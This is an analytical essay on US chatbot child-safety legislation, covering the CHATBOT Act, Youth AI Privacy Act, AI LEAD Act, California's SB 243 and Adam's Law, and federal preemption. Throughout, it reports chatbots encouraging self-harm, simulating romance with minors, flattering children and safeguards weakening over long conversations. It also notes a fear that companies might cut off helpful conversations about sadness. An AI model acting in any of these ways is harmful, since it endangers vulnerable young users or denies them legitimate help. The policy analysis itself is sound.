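The CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, relies mainly on parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says companies would have to offer "family accounts" through which parents oversee their children's use. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the strictest settings would apply by default. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the version introduced in April would let a teenager have an account outside the family account, but its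 safeguards would stay at the strictest settings.

Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or materially assisting a suicide. They would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there was a family account, alert the parents. These rules would apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which Legis1's preview of the markup gives as examples of chatbots that parents could control. The bill would also require the parental consent that the CHAT Act 2.0 dropped.

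The Senate Commerce Committee lists Kim's two amendments to the CHATBOT Act only as "Kim 1" and "Kim 2", both modified, so it is unclear whether he took anything from the CHAT Act 2.0. Similar provisions in the two bills do not show that he did, because some may have come from another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act. The office of Sen. John Curtis, a Utah Republican who cosponsors the CHATBOT Act, says that is the source of its reminders that a chatbot is not a person, its suicide alerts and its ban on obscene material.

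EFF opposes the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). The objection in the title has some force, because a parent who trusts a 17-year-old to use a chatbot alone would still have to consent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also opposed the CHATBOT Act, KOSA and the Youth AI Privacy Act. It prefers the parental tools that companies already offer.

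Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) focuses on data and on features that keep children talking. The substitute text he brought to the markup covers any chatbot that simulates interpersonal interaction. A company could not send notifications to users it knew were minors, reward them for time spent, have the chatbot message them first, or show them the typing bubbles that make the chatbot look like a person. It also could not advertise to them, profile their personalities, or train its models on their data, except to find and fix risks of harm.

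The substitute would also let a chatbot draw only on what a minor had told it in the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. If a girl used Replika only in the evenings, it could not draw on what she had said the night before. Parents could extend the session to up to 30 days. Markey's text justifies the limit on grounds of both privacy and safety, because safeguards against harmful replies tend to weaken in long conversations.

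Cruz moved to remove the 30-day limit. Casper reported that the committee kept it, but LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that Cruz won 15–13 on party lines, and the committee's record lists his amendment as adopted. Without the limit, the approved bill is considerably looser than the CHAT Act 2.0, which bans memory.

Markey's substitute would have let parents sue for actual and punitive damages, but the committee removed that right, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. The substitute also let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the bill. It expressly did not require companies to check ages, so its protections would depend on whether a company knew a user's age or the circumstances made it obvious.

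### Liability: the AI LEAD Act and the Garcia ruling

Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when a defective one causes harm. The bill covers AI generally, so a court would not need to decide whether a chatbot was a companion. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured people could sue.

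Two of the bill's theories of liability matter most for chatbots. In a defective design claim, the family would argue that the developer designed the product without reasonable care and that this caused the harm. They might point to an available safer design, such as one that ended a role-play when a child mentioned suicide. In a failure-to-warn claim, they would argue that the company did not adequately warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The bill also allows claims over broken promises about a product and over unreasonably dangerous products. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or misused that system.

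Families already bring such claims under state law, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought in federal court in Florida, was an early test of that question for chatbots. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She held that Character.AI could be a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as inadequate age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. She also let claims proceed against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

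The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. Conway accepted that they could invoke their users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She left open whether it could later be found to be speech and whether the app caused Setzer's death. The parties settled before trial, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products by statute, but it could not decide whether the First Amendment protects their output.

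There is a serious case against this kind of liability. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury that reads a dead child's chat logs may find it hard to judge what would have happened without the conversations. A language model also gives different replies to similar messages, so it is hard to say which design change would have prevented a particular reply. Large companies can absorb a bad verdict more easily than small ones. EFF's prediction about the GUARD Act also applies here, since a company afraid of damages might end every conversation about sadness, including those that help.

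These are reasons to define defects carefully and demand good evidence of causation, but they do not seem strong enough to rule out lawsuits. A suit can force a company to hand over its tests and internal warnings, which the FTC has requested but not published. It can also compensate a family, though neither CHAT Act would let families sue. But lawsuits provide a remedy only after the harm, so liability can't replace safeguards that work from the first time a child uses a chatbot.

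Even a right to sue may be of little use if a company's terms send disputes to private arbitration. On November 16, 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill under which an agreement made before a dispute could not force a case about a minor harmed online into arbitration. At a hearing about the gaming platform Roblox the next day, the law professor Myriam Gilles said that a right ending in secret arbitration was "a right in name only", according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

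### The floor and the defense bill

By early December 2026, the House vote on the KIDS Act was the only floor vote on record for any of these proposals in the current Congress. The GUARD Act had been on the Senate calendar since May. After the August markup, Cruz said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. There was no public sign that the AI LEAD Act had left committee.

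The defense bill offered another route, because Congress passes one every year and members often attach unrelated measures. As of November 17, the package of amendments to the Senate's version included a bill by Hawley and Durbin on online child sexual exploitation, Mollenkamp reported. That bill would let more victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse. She did not mention KOSA or any of the chatbot bills as part of the package. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defense bill in the session's closing days.

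## State chatbot laws and the dispute over federal preemption

Five states enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), before either chamber of Congress had voted on a chatbot bill. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 more bills, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). These bills have support from both parties. A federal law could add to the state laws or preempt them, and for a child in a state with strict rules, that choice may matter more than anything else in the CHAT Act.

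### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, a month after Husted introduced the first CHAT Act, and the California law took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. It must respond in a human-like way, be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. ChatGPT can do all of this for a lonely user who keeps coming back, so SB 243 may well cover it, although the two CHAT Acts probably don't.

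SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or research, video game characters that can't discuss much besides the game, and standalone voice assistants that don't form relationships. The exclusions in the CHAT Act 2.0 are so similar that Husted and Kim probably took them from California's law or from a state bill modeled on it.

SB 243 requires a company to tell users that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. An app that makes this obvious might not have to tell adults. The company also may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The company must publish details of the protocol. This rule protects adults too, whereas the alerts and crisis referrals in the CHAT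 Acts are only for minors. But SB 243 does not require anyone to tell a parent when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

Three further duties apply when the company "knows" that a user is a minor:

- It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI.
- It must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

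A written sexual role-play could be lawful under the last duty, because it contains no images and the chatbot might never tell the child to do anything. A bigger weakness is that the protections apply only if the company "knows" the user is a minor, and SB 243 does not require companies to check ages. A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 loses all three protections unless the company learns the truth some other way. The law does require a general warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

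From July 1, 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use. The office will post the data, which should give the public some of the information the FTC has requested but not released, though the count won't show whether the referrals helped.

SB 243 also includes a private right of action, which both CHAT Acts lack. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of class actions under the new state laws. If 10,000 teenagers could each show an injury from one missing reminder, the minimum damages would total $10 million, but such injuries would often be hard to show.

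### The AB 1064 veto and Adam's Law

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, providing unsupervised therapy, or putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

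Newsom wrote in his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had made a similar objection, saying that a general model could give weight-loss tips that help most users but harm one whose eating disorder the company doesn't know about. Bauer-Kahan replied that her bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed its failure on tech lobbying.

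Newsom's objection was good because a language model's answers vary, and no developer can show that a model will never flatter a child too much. A bill that bases liability on what a chatbot is capable of, instead of on whether its developer took reasonable care, comes close to a ban even if its sponsor doesn't intend one.

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which addresses many of the same harms under a different legal standard. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Its text requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, praising a child excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support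 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A company that took such measures but failed to prevent the harm would have a defense that AB 1064 did not offer.

Adam's Law also closes the loophole in the word "knows" by requiring a company to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the company will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes along (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). Where that signal is missing, as it often will be in a web browser, the company must meet a separate standard that California's attorney general is writing. The draft rules allow face scans and identity documents but reject a typed birth date, which version 2.0 of the CHAT Act would accept.

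Children's accounts will start with conversational memory and push notifications off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The mother of the girl who talks to Replika most evenings could therefore turn the chatbot's memory back on, which the CHAT Act 2.0 would not allow. Neither measure would let her consent to a simulated boyfriend for her daughter.

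When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets a company either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher's statement that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm leaves out the second option. A company need not choose the parent if the alert could put the child in serious danger, an exception missing from both CHAT Acts. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously hurt himself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

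Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a step the CHAT Act 2.0 would not require. Independent audits will be required from 2029, but companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages, but not for the automatic $1,000 in SB 243. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

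Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties that replace them do not start until July 1. Read literally, the text leaves children in California without the three-hour reminder or its replacement for six months. Another bill, SB 300, would amend the same section and might close the gap if it became law. LegiScan's *CA SB300* showed it before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July 2026.

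### How other states differ

Most state laws resemble SB 243 in requiring some combination of disclosures and crisis protocols. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws through the first half of the year and sees signs of a consensus. But four states have made choices that California did not make in SB 243:

- New York requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and the reminder goes to all users. SB 243 guarantees repeated reminders only to known minors.
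- Colorado requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, Eichen and Leong report, so a company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its product is not a companion.
- Washington's law addresses sycophancy.
- Utah's law, which concerns mental health chatbots, restricts advertising during conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising.

New York's rule is the one most likely to help an adult like Thongbue Wongbandue, who mistook a chatbot for a person.

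### Lobbying over definitions

*Six states, one playbook*, published by the news site Transformer in March 2026, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with similar changes that favored companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excluded popular Google or Meta products. The bills limited lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also carefully defined when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

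Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and a company representative proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that tech companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products.

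Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. The Chamber of Progress also objected to how the bills define a known minor, arguing that Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on users' behavior. Bagchi said companies had no way to verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

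Bagchi's privacy argument is reasonable and resembles the one the R Street coalition made against the first CHAT Act. However, it does not justify exempting chatbots from the rules because they are built into a search engine or social network. The similar wording of the bills in six states is good evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence that Google wrote them.

The lobbying had mixed results. Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills, while Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, according to Gluck and Fryc. Colorado's age-estimation rule suggests that its legislature did not simply accept a weak definition of a known minor.

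### What a federal law could do to state laws

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. Congress can also say in a statute how much state law it wants to displace. A preemption clause can take three main forms:

- A federal minimum lets states require more than the federal law does.
- A bar on conflicting state law displaces a state rule only if companies cannot obey both rules or the state rule obstructs the federal one.
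- A bar on all state law on the subject displaces state rules even where there is no conflict.

Reminder rules show how these forms of preemption differ. Gluck and Fryc list a three-hour interval for the House KIDS Act, while Washington requires hourly reminders for minors. Washington's rule would survive under a federal minimum. It would probably also survive a bar on conflicting state laws, because a company that reminds children every hour also satisfies a three-hour rule. If Congress barred all state law on chatbot safety, the hourly rule would no longer apply. Such a bar might also end the right to sue under SB 243 and, depending on its wording, ordinary negligence claims like those that bereaved families have brought.

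The CHAT Act 2.0 contains a limited version of the second form. Section 12 of the U.S. Senate text preserves state laws on the privacy and security of personal information "except to the extent such law is inconsistent with this Act". It leaves unclear whether a stricter state law is inconsistent. For example, California bans the sale of data that a chatbot gathers from a child, while the CHAT Act 2.0 would allow it with a parent's consent. A company could obey both by never selling the data, so California's ban should remain in force. The federal appeals court for California reasoned similarly in *Jones v. Google*, holding that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act's ban on "inconsistent" state law did not block state claims over the same conduct.

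Section 12 does not mention state laws on suicide protocols, romantic role-play or lawsuits. A company might argue that because the section preserves only privacy law, Congress meant to displace the rest. This argument would be weak because courts generally want clearer evidence before they find that a federal law displaces all state law in a field such as health and safety. They would more likely ask whether each state rule conflicted with the Act. Husted and Kim could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence that allowed states to protect minors more strongly.

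As introduced by Blumenthal and Blackburn in May 2025, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would displace only conflicting state laws and expressly allow states to give minors greater protection. A House bill of the same name, from December 2025, would have barred state laws that "relate to" its provisions. The KIDS Act includes a section on the same subject, but House Republicans revised that package before the vote in June 2026, so the version that passed may differ from the December wording.

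The GUARD Act would change the effect of state law regardless of its preemption language. Much of Adam's Law regulates companion chatbots that admit children, and the GUARD Act would require companies to keep children out. California's rules would then matter mainly for chatbots that meet the state's definition of a companion but not the federal one. The CHATBOT Act would leave the states more room, because a company could offer Cruz's family accounts and also follow California's time limits. Only a broad preemption clause would necessarily displace those limits.

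### The fight over a single national rule

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with an exception for child safety, but the exception did not protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

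Husted therefore voted to remove it, but the vote is weak evidence of his views, since Cruz did the same after negotiating the compromise. Husted's bills, both of which would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, are better evidence. Neither his vote nor the text of version 2.0 suggests that he wanted to override state laws protecting children.

House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill late in 2025 but left it out. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also asked White House advisers to propose a federal law overriding state AI rules that conflicted with the administration's policy.

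The order said that the recommendation for Congress should not override state child safety protections, but it did not extend this exception to the task force. The Justice Department could still challenge a chatbot law, perhaps by arguing that it violates the First Amendment or burdens interstate commerce. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress.

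In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a joint draft. By early December, Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws. The state laws remained in force after the midterm elections, and any pending preemption bill has the same January 3 deadline as the chatbot bills.

Supporters of a national rule point out that companies usually offer the same chatbot everywhere but now face state laws with different definitions of a companion, different tests for whether a company knows a user's age, and different rights to sue. A large company can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may follow the strictest state's law or stop serving teenagers. California could end up setting policy for families in Ohio, who cannot vote there. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes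 federal rules for minors, including crisis protocols, notices that chatbots are not sentient, and a ban on gamified rewards.

Opponents of preemption answer that Congress may replace strong state rules with weak federal ones. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then preempting the states was "a nonstarter" for child safety advocates. The record supports them, since California strengthened its law within a year, while Congress sent no chatbot safety bill to the president. The CHAT Act 2.0 also appears to borrow from SB 243, which suggests that state laws can help Congress write better federal ones.

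Uniform rules make the most sense for definitions and age checks, where a common standard could cut costs without taking much protection from children. Even there, companies may find the differences manageable, since Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California. The case for uniformity is much weaker for reminders and time limits, which a company can adjust by state. A federal minimum would give some protection to children in states without chatbot laws and let stricter states do more, though it would leave companies with some extra work.
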